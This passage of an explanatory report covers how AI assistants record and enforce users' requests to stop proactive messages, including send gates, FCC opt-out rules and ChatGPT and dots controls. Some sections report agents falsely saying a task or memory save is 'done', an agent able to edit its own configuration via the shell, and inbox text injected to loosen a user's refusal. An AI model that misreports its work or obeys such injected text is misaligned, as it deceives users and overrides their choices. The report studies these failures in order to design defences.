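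The one exception allows an app to make notifications quieter. Pitsch's *Allow apps to downgrade importance in createNotificationChannel* lets an app lower a channel's importance if the user hasn't altered any of the channel's settings. Android therefore has to record who made each choice. Android Developers documents a method that reports whether the user has chosen a channel's importance, even if the user only confirmed the app's choice. Assistants could usefully keep the same kind of record. If it shows that "off" was the user's choice and not a default, a later update can change the defaults without changing the user's refusal.

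Before Android 8.0, users could change how an app's notifications behaved only if the app offered the option. Lew (2017), in *Working With Android Notification Channels*, gives the example of Trello, a project-planning app with its own sound and vibration settings. Android 8.0 took control of both, so Trello's settings no longer had any effect.

Android also has a notification permission that covers the whole app. According to the Android Open Source Project, the phone's permission system has stored this setting since Android 13. If the user refuses permission, Android blocks all the app's channels, including any the user had left on. Android Developers' *Notification runtime permission* lists a few exemptions, including notifications for media playback and call notifications from apps that manage their own phone calls. An assistant that phones people might qualify for the second exemption.

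Android enforces the user's choice for a channel but doesn't check what the app posts there. The app could post a check-in under "Flight changes", or create a new channel called "Wellness" with any importance level.

### What "the model cannot override it" requires

A company can accurately say that the model can't override a setting if the model can't clear the field, messages on every channel go through the gate, the gate blocks messages when it can't read the record, and the stricter rule applies when rules conflict. Existing products meet only some of these conditions.

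A system can easily fall just short of the first condition, as OpenClaw seems to by default. Its tool for editing its own configuration lets an agent change only a short list of settings, including prompts and the choice of model. But the configuration is also a file on the owner's computer, where an OpenClaw agent can by default run shell commands without approval. Unless the owner has restricted the shell or put the agent in a sandbox, the agent could presumably edit the file directly.

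Other people may also be able to clear the field. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an OpenClaw bug that let someone other than the owner turn message delivery back on after the owner had turned it off. The software checked whether the person was allowed to issue commands, but not whether they were the owner. OpenClaw fixed the bug in March 2026. A cautious product could let the assistant turn proactive messages off when asked, but require the user to turn them back on from the settings page.

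A gate can miss a channel if a developer attaches it to one tool and forgets that another does the same job. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code hook attached to the file-editing tools won't run when Claude changes a file through a shell command. Similarly, a gate on an assistant's texting tool won't block its emails. Retries need the check too. OSV's *CVE-2026-43583* (2026) describes another OpenClaw bug, in which media recovered from a delivery queue after a restart could bypass the rules for its group.

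Products differ most in what happens when the check itself breaks. Nylas blocks the message if it can't evaluate a blocking rule. A Claude Code hook can block an action by exiting with code 2 or by returning a decision to deny it, but if its script fails with any other error code, the action goes ahead. A typo in the script could therefore disable the block, and the only sign would be an error notice in the transcript, which probably nobody reads during a scheduled run.

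A record can also be readable but empty. If someone deletes a list on Nylas, the rules that refer to it stop matching its values, and messages to those addresses go out again. In a gate that stores refusals, an erased list looks the same as the empty list of a user who never refused anything. The gate in the pseudocode stores permissions, so an empty record means no proactive messages. The drawback is that a failure in the settings database also delays the flight notice, and a notice about an earlier departure isn't much use three hours late. That's a reason to repair the database quickly, and perhaps to keep a backup copy of the record, but not to deliver everything whenever the database is down.

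The last condition conflicts with how people phrase exceptions. When several Claude Code hooks respond to the same action, the most restrictive answer applies, and a hook that returns "allow" can't cancel a rule that denies. But in OpenClaw's alert settings, the more specific setting overrides the general one, so an owner who turns alerts off in general will still get them on a WhatsApp account if that account's own setting is on.

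Most people would understand "no messages, except about my flight" to mean that the specific exception overrides the general refusal. If the system stored that request as two rules and the stricter one always won, the refusal would block the flight notice. One solution is to store the whole request as a single list of permitted triggers, containing only flight changes. The exception then has no second rule to conflict with, and the stricter rule wins only when separate controls disagree, such as the account setting and the phone's permission.

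### Weaknesses of settings

A gate can meet all these conditions and still disappoint the user, partly because its categories are coarse. In the request for no check-ins except in exam week, and never about the user's father, a field can hold the date range but probably not the forbidden subject. Nylas' *Set policies on an AI agent inbox* recommends combining rules that the platform enforces with a check in the developer's own code for context that the platform can't evaluate.

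In an assistant, the switch would be the first check, and the second could be a model that compares each draft with the user's exact words. The second check should only be able to block messages, so that it might mistakenly block a welcome one but couldn't let through anything the switch forbids. For this user, the switch would allow check-ins only during exam week, and the model would screen those for mentions of the father. The model would sometimes miss a mention, so that part of the request couldn't be guaranteed the way the exam-week limit could.

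Check-ins can also appear in ordinary answers. The user asks when the flight boards, and the assistant replies, "6:40. By the way, how did the interview go?" The gate delivers the whole reply because the user wrote first. Amazon's Alexa is known for its "By the way" suggestions, and *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI* (Selland, 2026) mentions them in a complaint about AI that speaks uninvited.

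Nylas rules can block new messages and allow replies, but Nylas counts an email as a reply if it refers to an earlier one. After a stop request, an assistant could therefore still send a check-in as a reply to a thread from January. A developer could prevent this with a stricter check that ties each reply to a particular message from the user and blocks further replies to that message once the assistant has answered it.

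The setting still doesn't stop the model from adding a check-in question to an answer the user requested. The question interrupts less than a new message would, since the user is already reading, but someone who asked for no check-ins would reasonably feel ignored. A developer could have the model return its answer and any additions in separate fields and discard the additions, but the model could still put the question in the answer field. An instruction in memory works better here, although the model may not follow it.

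A new channel that nobody connected to the gate is a more serious weakness, because messages resume even though the user's setting hasn't changed. One team at a company might build a "Check-ins" switch for app notifications, and another might add texting a year later. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, recommends denying delivery by default and listing each permitted destination, partly to prevent surprises when developers add channels. The developer must then also list the conversation a request came from, or the agent can't reply.

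A company can make mistakes less likely by letting only the gate hold the credentials for texting, email and notifications. A new channel then can't send anything until its developers connect it to the gate. But denying by default also means that users miss new messages they would have wanted, such as a fraud warning, until they find out they can allow them.

Android can have the same problem, since an app can add a channel after the user has reviewed the existing ones. Lew advises developers to create all their channels at once so that users see the full list, rather than "sneaking in" new ones later, but users can't count on every developer to follow this advice. Refusing the app-wide permission blocks future channels too, but it also blocks the flight alert.

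The sender can also relabel a check-in as essential. In sample code from Batch, a push-notification service, a flag in the message sends it to an "important" channel, so whoever writes the message also picks its category. Having the scheduler's code set the label solves this problem when the model writes the message. But if the company relabels messages, no gate it runs can protect the user, because it also writes the gate. The company can at least keep the list of essential messages short and public. PraisonAI recommends storing the send policy with the rest of the code, so that changes to it go through review and leave a history.

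The phone's settings are the user's best protection here. MoEngage, which sells push messaging to marketers, tells its customers that people can block a notification channel regardless of the importance the sender gave it. But if a company sends its check-ins through a "Flight changes" channel, the user can't block them without also blocking the flight notices.

Finally, a setting only helps users who can find it. In October 2026, Selland was at the gym when Workout Buddy, an Apple feature, began offering spoken encouragement through a pair of AirPods. Selland had apparently agreed to it while clicking through a setup screen. Turning it off took several workouts. The iPhone's menus didn't help, and asking Siri added to the confusion. The switch was in the Workout app on the Apple Watch, and each type of exercise had its own, so turning the voice off for weightlifting left it on for the elliptical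 trainer.

This is one person's experience, and others may have found the switch sooner. But each switch seems to have worked as designed, and the user still had to hear the voice again after turning it off. Adding categories would make the settings less coarse but would make this problem worse, unless a single master switch controls them all and new categories are off by default for anyone who has used it.

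An Android app can also open the settings page for a single notification channel, so an assistant could put a "turn these off" button under every check-in. It would be better for the assistant to change the setting itself when the user tells it to stop. Selland asked Siri to stop, and if Siri had been able to turn off all those switches, the messages would have stopped at the first workout.

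## Turning what the user said into a stored preference

An assistant that changes its own settings when the user tells it to stop has five things to do with the user's sentence:

1. Detect that the message contains a stop request.
2. Settle the scope: which messages, on which channels, for how long.
3. Write the record.
4. Confirm to the user what the record now contains.
5. Let the user undo it.

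The first two steps need a model because people phrase these requests in many ways. Ordinary software can and should handle the other three, because a model can generate a confirmation without saving anything.

### Detecting the request

Wang and colleagues built a detector of this kind to fix the losses they had measured in compaction. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each message the user sends and adds any lasting instruction to a separate list. It uses the assistant's previous message only to work out what a phrase like "do that going forward" refers to. For each instruction, it saves a one-sentence version and the user's words that support it. After compaction, the software attaches the list to the summary.

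| Type of history | Constraints on the list | Compliance, summary only | Compliance, summary and list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research runs | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chats | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The compliance test offered two answers, and a model that had never seen the constraint picked the right one about half the time, so 54% is close to guessing. The list recovered nearly all of what compaction had lost. The detector is also fast, taking at most 13 seconds for a chat with about 257 user messages, or a twentieth of a second per message.

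The detector did worst on constraints about what the assistant may do, which include "stop checking in on me", so the averages understate the problem for stop requests. It caught 88.2% of these constraints overall and 82.7% in chats, so it missed about one in six in the setting most like a personal assistant. The chat figure comes from only three constraints, repeated across many chats. The test constraints also opened with "For the rest of this session", which makes it obvious that they should last. People rarely talk like that, so a detector would probably miss more of their actual requests.

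The model may not follow even a perfect list, because the list is only text. In the chat test by Wang and colleagues, 6.6% of answers broke the constraint with the list attached. In a more realistic test, where the model could write freely and use tools, it broke a constraint placed right after the summary only 0.3% of the time. For an assistant that wakes 48 times a day, those rates would mean between three unwanted check-ins a day and one a week. Neither test involved check-ins, so this is only a rough range. A product can do better if the detector's output changes the setting that the send gate reads.

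A detector also has to tell lasting requests from temporary ones, and requests to the assistant from remarks about other people. *Jarvis* (2026), which describes a voice assistant, gives three useful examples. "I usually spend forty dollars" is worth keeping, "Only sixty tonight" applies to one task, and "tell him I'll call back" isn't addressed to the assistant. In the same way, "don't message me during the meeting" expires when the meeting ends, and "my brother won't leave me alone" isn't a request for the assistant to stop.

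### Accepting ordinary language

American rules on automated phone calls and texts offer a precedent for honouring a stop request however the person words it. Under the Federal Communications Commission's *Strengthening the Ability of Consumers to Stop Robocalls* (2024), people could withdraw consent in any reasonable manner that clearly expressed the wish, and companies couldn't insist on a single official method. Replying to a text with "stop", "quit", "end", "revoke", "opt out", "cancel" or "unsubscribe" always counted. Other wording could count too, depending on the circumstances, as could a voicemail or an email.

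According to National Law Review's *FCC Adopts Overhaul of TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026), a change that took effect on 25 November 2026 lets callers require people to revoke consent through one or more of three methods: a voice or key-press menu during the call, a reply containing one of the seven words, or a designated website or phone number. Callers must clearly disclose the required method in each call or text, and may then ignore requests made any other way. Callers that don't require a specific method must still accept any reasonable one. In both cases, they have up to ten business days to comply.

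These rules cover calls and texts that need the recipient's consent and use an automatic dialling system or an artificial or prerecorded voice. They don't cover notifications inside an app. An assistant that phones people might fall under them, since Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) counts AI-generated calls as artificial voice. Whether texts are covered would depend largely on how the company sends them. Few assistant makers are therefore likely to have a legal duty to follow the "any reasonable means" standard, but most can use it as a model.

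The reasons for dropping a general duty to honor opt-outs however they are worded don't apply well to assistants. The September draft of the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026) cites the cost of interpreting unusual wording, which often meant paying staff to read it. One commenter also complained that some people deliberately avoided clear opt-out instructions so that they could sue. Consumer advocates accepted exclusive methods as long as they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed. But an assistant already interprets ordinary language for every other request. If it can rebook a hotel from a casual sentence, its maker can hardly argue that "please stop texting me" is too hard to interpret.

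The seven words are still useful as a backup. Software can recognize them without calling a model when a user sends one as a one-word reply to a proactive message, so "stop" would work even if the model misreads other replies.

### "Not now" and "leave me alone"

Some requests are unclear even to a careful human reader. A product then has to weigh two mistakes: blocking a message the user wanted, at cost F, and sending one the user didn't want, at cost M. Let *p* be the probability that the user meant to stop this kind of message. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)F and sending has an expected cost of *p*M. Blocking is cheaper when

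*p* > F / (F + M)

If an unwanted check-in is four times as bad as a missing one, the assistant should stop checking in when there is more than a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance that the user meant to ask for that. Above this threshold, it should stop even if it thinks the user probably meant something else.

The threshold for stopping messages should depend on the kind of message, because mistakes do more harm with some kinds than with others. Missing a flight change might be 20 times as bad as getting an unwanted notice about one, which puts the threshold for flight notices at 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose the user snaps "leave me alone" and the model estimates a 60% chance that they want all messages to stop, rather than being annoyed with the current conversation. Check-ins stop because 60% is above their 20% threshold, but flight notices continue because it is below 95%.

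A user who says "not now" clearly wants quiet, but it is unclear for how long. The same rule can set the expiry. If the chance that the user still wants quiet halves every day, a made-up rate for this example, it falls below 20% after about two and a third days, and check-ins could resume on the third day. A real product would need data on when people welcome messages again. Until it has some, a fixed pause of a few days is a reasonable substitute.

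Existing memory systems are often designed to avoid wrong entries, even if they miss some real ones. *Jarvis* saves a personal fact only when its decision model is at least 80% confident that the speaker is stating a lasting fact or asking the assistant to remember one. Wang and colleagues' detector discards uncertain cases. By the formula, an 80% threshold makes sense when a wrong entry does four times as much harm as a missing one, which may be true of a spending limit. A product that reused the same detector for stop requests would fail to save many of them.

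The formula has weak points. A model's 60% confidence may not mean that it is right 60% of the time, and nobody can measure F and M precisely. The company also chooses the numbers, and one that profits from engagement has a reason to set M low.

Asking is often better than guessing, and it's easy when the user has just written, because the question can go in the reply. The FCC's 2024 rule put sensible limits on such questions. A sender with several categories of message could ask once which ones the person meant, but it couldn't try to change the person's mind and had to treat silence as a refusal of everything that required consent. Under the FCC's new rules, callers can apply a "stop" sent in reply to an informational message to that category alone. The FCC had concluded that applying it more broadly could cut people off from fraud alerts when they only wanted fewer payment reminders. It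 is now consulting on whether to allow clarifying questions under the new rules.

An assistant can combine the two approaches. If the user replies "stop" to a check-in, the assistant ends check-ins immediately and asks in the same reply whether to stop other messages too. If the user doesn't answer, the assistant applies the thresholds, so daily suggestions would probably stop and flight notices would continue.

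### The fields of the record

Here is the record for "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes."

| Field | Value | Stored as |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The user who wrote the message | Setting |
| Channels | All, including any added later | Setting |
| Kinds of message | All proactive messages: off | Setting |
| Exceptions | Changes to the booked flight: on | Setting |
| Start | 3 March, immediately | Setting |
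| Expiry | Refusal: none. Exception: when the flight lands | Setting |
| User's words | "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes." | Text |
| Who may lift it | The user | Setting |

The send gate needs only the list of permitted triggers, which software can work out from the record. Here, the list has one entry, `flight_change`.

The person field matters when two people share an account, as couples and small businesses often do. If one of them asks not to be contacted, the assistant shouldn't stop contacting the other. If the product can't tell them apart, it could ask, or apply the refusal to the phone number or device it came from.

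"My flight" means a particular flight, so the exception should expire when the plane lands, but the refusal should stay in force. If the whole record had one expiry date, check-ins would start again the day the user got home. If the user later books another trip, the assistant can ask during the booking whether to notify them of changes to that one too.

Separate fields also help preserve the conditions attached to a request. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term memories of two personal agents and found errors where memory kept the content of a proposal but dropped the conditions on its validity. The same kind of error could turn "No check-ins until after my exam" into "does not want check-ins." With a separate expiry field, software can at least detect that the expiry is missing.

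The user's exact words belong in the record because every other field is an interpretation of them. If the company later splits "check-ins" into "wellness" and "productivity", it can reread the sentence to work out what the user would want. The words also apply to check-ins the gate can't detect, such as a question about yesterday's interview at the end of an ordinary answer, so the model needs to read the user's words each time it writes a reply. When the text and the setting disagree, the setting should decide what goes out, and the text should only be used to limit contact further.

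### Limits on contact and limits on a topic

Some people who seem to want less contact actually want the assistant to drop a subject. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. After the couple separated, he told the chatbot so that it would leave her out of a trip it was helping him plan. It then kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a bad day at work, it connected that to the divorce. He objected, but the chatbot "wouldn't let go of it."

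He needed a topic boundary, which limits what the assistant brings up, no matter who writes first. A do-not-contact preference wouldn't have helped him, because he had started each of these conversations and a send gate would have delivered every remark. "Stop checking in on me" is a contact boundary, and it doesn't forbid any subject.

Deleting the memory wouldn't have worked either, since the chatbot might then have put his wife back into the travel plans. The fact was useful for planning travel but unwelcome in other tasks. Del Rosario instead used separate chatbots for separate parts of his life, and an anonymous mode for anything sensitive.

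Memory systems seem prone to recording passing remarks as lasting traits. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models chatted with a user about something mundane, such as organizing a garage, and the user mentioned anxiety or discomfort with numbers in passing. The models then wrote memory notes. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark as a trait. The effect on later answers was smaller, and only one model clearly acted on the trait beyond what any earlier chat would have caused.

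A topic boundary has to be mostly text, because software can't reliably recognize every mention of a divorce. But software can control when the model receives the memory. If the entry about the separation had the field "use for: travel planning", the retrieval code could withhold it from a conversation about work, making the model much less likely to mention it. Google has introduced a similar control that blocks specific information from resurfacing while personalization stays on.

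When someone says "stop asking about my divorce", the detector should record a topic to avoid and leave the contact settings unchanged. "Stop asking how I'm doing" could be a request to avoid a topic or to stop contact, so it is worth asking the user which they meant.

### When "done" isn't true

An assistant can reply "Done, no more check-ins" without storing anything. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) describes a case of this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. The user asked it to remember some family notes, including a teacher's recommended counting range of 1 to 20. The model claimed to have added the plan but never called the memory tool, and it didn't have the range when the user later asked for it.

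No one knows how often assistants falsely say they have saved a contact preference, but false claims of success have been counted in other tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents built on eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those they told the customer that the job was done. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, agents made this false claim in about one conversation in ten. The share of failures that included a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

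Switching off check-ins is simpler than rebooking a flight, so agents should fail outright less often. But when an agent does fail at an easy task, it may be more likely to report success. Advani looked at failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, in which the agent had reported either success or failure. Agents reported success in 88% of these runs on the easiest tasks and in 70% on the hardest. These results come from older models such as GPT-4o, and newer ones may report failures more accurately.

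In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the phone independently, there were far fewer false claims, at 3% of failures. This fits the idea that an agent's false "done" is less likely to go unnoticed when someone else can check, though Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on a single type of task.

Asking a second model to check the first is less reliable than it sounds. With 10% of conversations flagged for review, the best of Advani's model judges caught 13% of the false claims, while a simple classifier based on word patterns caught 72%. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a judge did detect that an agent had said a handbook was attached when it wasn't, but that judge was checking a specific criterion against the agent's tool calls.

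A setting needs no judge, because software can simply read the field. The remedy is to build the confirmation from the result of the write:

```
result = write_record(user, new_record)
saved  = read_record(user)

if result.ok and saved == new_record:
    show(summary_of(saved), undo_button)
else:
    show("Not saved. You may still get check-ins.",
         link_to_settings)
```

For the flight example, the user would see something like "Unsolicited messages: off. Changes to your booked flight: on." The function `summary_of` fills in a fixed template, so the model doesn't choose the wording. *Jarvis* also tells the user it has saved something only after the system confirms the write.

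The summary also lets the user catch misinterpretations. If the detector dropped the exception, the user can see that notices about flight changes are turned off and correct this while the flight is still weeks away.

Confirmation matters most when the detector misses the request, as Wang and colleagues' detector did with about one in six of the relevant constraints in chats. Nothing is stored, so no summary appears, and a user who notices can repeat the request or open the settings page. This only works if the user can tell the summary from a polite reply. The main model also receives the message and may well answer "Of course, I'll give you some space!" when nothing has changed. A product should therefore show the confirmation as a separate card and instruct the main model not to announce settings changes in its replies.

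The FCC's rule on confirmation texts is a good guide to tone. It lets a company send one text, without marketing, to confirm an opt-out, ideally within five minutes. An assistant that answers a stop request with "Are you sure? Our morning chats really seem to help you" pressures the user and doesn't confirm the request.

### Who may loosen the preference

Only the user should be able to turn messages back on. In practice, a refusal could also weaken if the model infers that the user has changed their mind, if the assistant's own suggestion is saved in memory as something the user agreed to, or if text from an outside source contains an instruction to change the preference.

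The threshold formula covers the first case. If check-ins should stop whenever there is more than a 20% chance that the user wants them to stop, the assistant should resume them only when it is at least 80% sure that the user wants them back. "You can start checking in again" meets that threshold, but "Thanks, that was useful" after a flight notice falls well below it.

Unanswered suggestions are more dangerous than they appear because an assistant may store them as confirmed. In an audit of two agents' memories, *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* found that 86% to 100% of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged appeared as confirmed information. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, describes a system called GAIA that guards against this by accepting the user's own statements as evidence and excluding the assistant's claims.

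Text in a connected inbox is the most exposed route for changing a stored preference, because anyone can send an email. A marketing message might include the line "The user would like daily updates again", and a model reading the inbox could act on it. Whether a preference can be loosened should therefore depend on where the request came from. When a timer or an incoming email starts a run, the user has sent no new message, so software can refuse any attempt to loosen the setting without considering the model's reasons.

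Pasted and attached text is harder to handle because it arrives in a message the user did send. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) addresses this by using a model to classify each sentence of a request to remember something. The model receives only the user's own words and marks whether they state the thing to be kept or only point to it, as in "Remember the settings in the attached file." It also separates preferences from standing rules and from permissions. A product could accept a change that allows more contact only when the user states it directly, and otherwise show the proposed change and wait for the user to tap to confirm.

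Emails in the user's inbox shouldn't be able to tighten or loosen the do-not-contact preference. Even tightening it can do harm, because a fraudster could send an email that switches off fraud warnings. The model can act on a weaker hint to reduce contact than to allow more, as long as the hint comes from the user.

Undoing a change is different from loosening it, because the user is correcting a mistake and should get back exactly what was there before. If a user who refused wellness tips in January undoes the March record, the tips should stay off. An undo button that switched everything on would erase a refusal the user never meant to withdraw, so the assistant has to keep the earlier version. GAIA already keeps superseded facts beside current ones, and Leon, another assistant in the same study, marks records as deleted and removes them permanently only after a set period.

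## What assistants on the market store and let users switch off

As of December 2026, if a user types "stop messaging me" to ChatGPT or one of OpenAI's dots, the request will probably be saved only as text. The controls that stop messages are elsewhere in the product, and none that OpenAI has described stops all messages. OpenClaw also stores text and settings separately, but its owner can open both. Much less is clear about Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse and Anthropic's Claude Duet.

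### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's memory used to be a list of separate facts. In June 2026 OpenAI began replacing the list with a prose profile sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. A request like "Stop checking in on me" doesn't obviously belong in any of those categories. The new system scored 71.3% for taking personal preferences into account, up from 31.4%, and 75.1% for keeping information up to date. At those rates, it could still often miss a preference when replying. OpenAI's examples concern replies, such as a travel plan for someone who likes quiet restaurants, so the scores don't measure whether ChatGPT would hold back a message.

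Saved memories and custom instructions are more reliable places for the request. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends one for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. Some users of the newer memory can go back to the saved list in settings. Custom instructions have allowed 5,000 characters on most paid plans since July 2026, up from 1,500. But edits to them apply only to future conversations, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, and it's unclear whether a new instruction would affect a recurring task that had already started.

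It also matters where the user types the request. Under the rules OpenAI listed in October 2026, a stop request can get stranded in several kinds of chat:

- A temporary chat can't create or update memories, so the request is lost unless the user saves the chat.
- Messages sent in a locked chat don't personalize regular chats while the lock is on.
- In a project with project-only memory, chats outside the project can't draw on what the user said inside it.

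The same thing can happen between accounts. Since 30 October, people have been able to stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts on a phone, and each account keeps its own memory and settings. These rules make sense for privacy, but someone annoyed by a message is unlikely to check which kind of chat is open before complaining.

Users can see only part of what ChatGPT has stored. The memory summary may leave out details, so a do-not-contact request could be in memory without appearing in the summary. A list of sources under some replies shows which memories or instructions ChatGPT used. The list could help explain why an unwanted message arrived, but it wouldn't include a do-not-contact request that ChatGPT failed to use. Saved memories are easier to check because each one is a separate item, and some accounts let users search them and see earlier versions.

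The summary also has an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a piece of information. It doesn't affect whether ChatGPT messages the user first, though someone could mistake it for a way to stop messages.

To stop scheduled messages, the user has to go to a different page, called Scheduled, which OpenAI added on 17 June 2026. It shows every active task and when it will next run, and lets the user pause, resume, edit or delete each one. This suits the request "Stop checking in on me. Only write if my flight changes" quite well, because the user can delete the check-in task and keep the one that watches the flight. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a single switch for all tasks, so a user who wanted to stop them all would have to go through them individually.

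OpenAI warned in the same announcement that unattended tasks may pause automatically after a period of inactivity. Someone who wants quiet is likely to set up a flight watch weeks before a trip and leave it alone. If it pauses, the user will hear nothing about a cancelled flight and will assume it is on time. It's worth opening the Scheduled page a day or two before leaving.

Some unsolicited messages may not appear on that page. Since September 2026, Americans who connect a credit report to ChatGPT have been able to get alerts about a new inquiry, account or address. Since August, ChatGPT's voice mode has been able to ask whether the user is still there when a background conversation goes quiet, and to end the session if nobody answers. The listed way to avoid that question is to turn off background conversations entirely.

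### Pulse and the memory switch

To turn off Pulse, the batch of updates that OpenAI launched in 2025 and delivered each morning, users had to open the personalization settings and switch off "Reference memories in Suggestions", a name that didn't mention Pulse or daily updates. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explained that this also stopped ChatGPT from using memories in any other proactive suggestion.

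Pulse needed both saved memories and chat history, so a user who turned memory off for privacy also lost the morning updates. Someone who later turned memory back on, perhaps to get better restaurant suggestions, might have started receiving the updates again the next day. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen in that case. When turning memory off also stops messages, it is hard to tell whether a user who does so wants the messages to stop or only objects to being remembered.

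A second switch, "Show Pulse in new chats", removed Pulse only from the main conversation window, and the updates were still available from the sidebar. That was enough for a user who mostly wanted Pulse out of sight.

Pulse handled typed preferences better than it handled the switch. Users could write what they did or didn't want to see the next day, and if they did so before 10 p.m., OpenAI aimed to apply it by morning. They could view and delete everything they had written in a feedback history, but they had no assurance that the next batch would follow their preferences.

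None of this still works as a way to stop the assistant from contacting a user. OpenAI announced Pulse's retirement on 17 June 2026 and gave Pro subscribers, the only people who still had it, another 14 days. By mid-November, *ChatGPT*, an OpenAI index of help articles, had no entry for Pulse. OpenAI's October description of ChatGPT's memory controls doesn't include "Reference memories in Suggestions" either. OpenAI notes that controls vary by plan and region, so some accounts may still have the switch, but Pulse no longer exists for it to turn off. Its effect on other suggestions is unconfirmed.

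Scheduled tasks replaced Pulse, which is an improvement for anyone who doesn't want unrequested updates. A user who liked the morning updates can ask ChatGPT for a daily briefing based on past chats and email, and can later delete that task without changing memory. People who had already turned Pulse off didn't have to do anything, because the briefing starts only on request. The main risk is that someone following a 2025 guide could look for a memory switch, or find one and turn it off, while the briefing keeps arriving.

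### Whether a dot can be made to leave its user alone

A dot can reach its user in more ways than Pulse could, and OpenAI is adding more. In December 2026, OpenAI listed the ChatGPT app, Slack, voice calls, Apple CarPlay and, for eligible Pro subscribers, text messages. It planned to give each dot an email address soon and was working on letting dots join meetings and raise problems unprompted. Dots were off by default in Enterprise workspaces at the September launch but on by default by December.

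OpenAI doesn't appear to have documented a control that stops a dot from writing to its own user in all of these places while leaving it running. Several controls do part of this, but they fall short in different ways.

The user can give a dot standing instructions in ordinary language. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* suggests one against nonurgent notifications between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. or at weekends, and another that limits alerts to things like a price drop of 20% or more. Instructions can express the flight exception exactly. They should also apply to texts, since a dot uses the same memory for texting as in the app. But the same article warns that telling a dot to respect privacy doesn't restrict what it can access. Likewise, telling it not to contact the user doesn't remove its ability to do so. OpenAI said in its December announcement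 that dots follow instructions better than they did at launch, but gave no figure.

**Custom Rules** are closer to an account setting. For each kind of action, the user chooses whether the dot may do it alone, must ask first, or can't do it at all, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026). OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists Custom Rules under "Clear rules for taking action", next to a separate check before a dot acts. If messaging the user were one of the actions, blocking it would be a do-not-contact preference, but it is unconfirmed whether the list includes it.

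The middle choice, asking first, would make no sense for a do-not-contact rule, because a dot can't ask someone for permission to write to them without writing to them. Any rule that makes a dot ask first produces more messages. Most of the advice in Tom's Guide is to have the assistant ask before buying, sending an email or moving an appointment. That's good advice, but it will disappoint a user who also wants quiet. For actions the user never wants, blocking is safer and quieter than asking.

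When nobody has given an OpenAI dot a task, it can still do proactive research by reading connected apps and saving private notes. The tools it uses for this can't directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reported on 30 September that neither the dot nor a Custom Rule can lift those limits. The limit on messages protects other people but doesn't cover the user, the one person the dot is supposed to report to.

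Disconnecting Gmail gives a dot less to write about, because it can no longer read the user's email. However, dots share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex, so disconnecting Gmail to get fewer messages from a dot would probably also break a scheduled task that checks Gmail for messages from an airline. The dot would keep whatever it had already saved from the inbox, and could still bring it up.

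Since December, a dot's profile has shown its work in progress across ChatGPT, Slack and text, and what it is monitoring in the background. The user can delete tasks there. Deleting a task helps with a recurring calendar report, but a check-in that the model initiates may never have been a task the user could delete.

The user can also pause the whole dot from its profile. This is the closest option to turning it off, but Tom's Guide warns that the user may need to separately stop scheduled tasks and any work the dot has handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex. A paused dot presumably sends no texts, but this is unconfirmed. Pausing also ends any flight watch that depends on the dot.

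The dot texts users only after they select texting in its profile. Someone who has already set it up could block the contact on their phone. The dot could still write in ChatGPT or Slack.

For the flight request, the most dependable arrangement is for the user to pause the dot, delete any check-in tasks, and have an ordinary ChatGPT scheduled task watch the flight. This avoids relying on the dot to be selective, but a paused dot does nothing else either. Someone who wants the dot to keep working has to put the request in its instructions and accept that it may sometimes write anyway.

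In its December announcement, OpenAI also introduced a Privacy Center for dots, which covers what they can access and do and how OpenAI uses the information. It refers readers to the dots system card, the product's safety document, for how it tests protections such as drafting an email to someone else and waiting for approval before sending it. OpenAI doesn't mention a switch for texts to the user in connection with either the Privacy Center or the system card.

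A do-not-contact request is harder to check in a dot's memory than in ChatGPT. As of 30 September, users couldn't view or edit a dot's individual memories, and Tom's Guide reported in its article on the Plus rollout that they still couldn't delete them one at a time. A user can ask the dot whether it remembers being told to stop, but the answer comes from the same model that may have failed to save the request.

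Being unable to delete a single memory is a bigger problem when that memory is wrong. Suppose a dot offers a morning check-in, the user doesn't answer, and the dot saves "User wants a morning check-in". The user can contradict that entry in the instructions and hope the model gives the newer text priority. Otherwise they have to reset the dot, which deletes its conversations, scheduled tasks and all its saved memories, including accurate ones such as the request to stop.

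### OpenClaw and the other assistants

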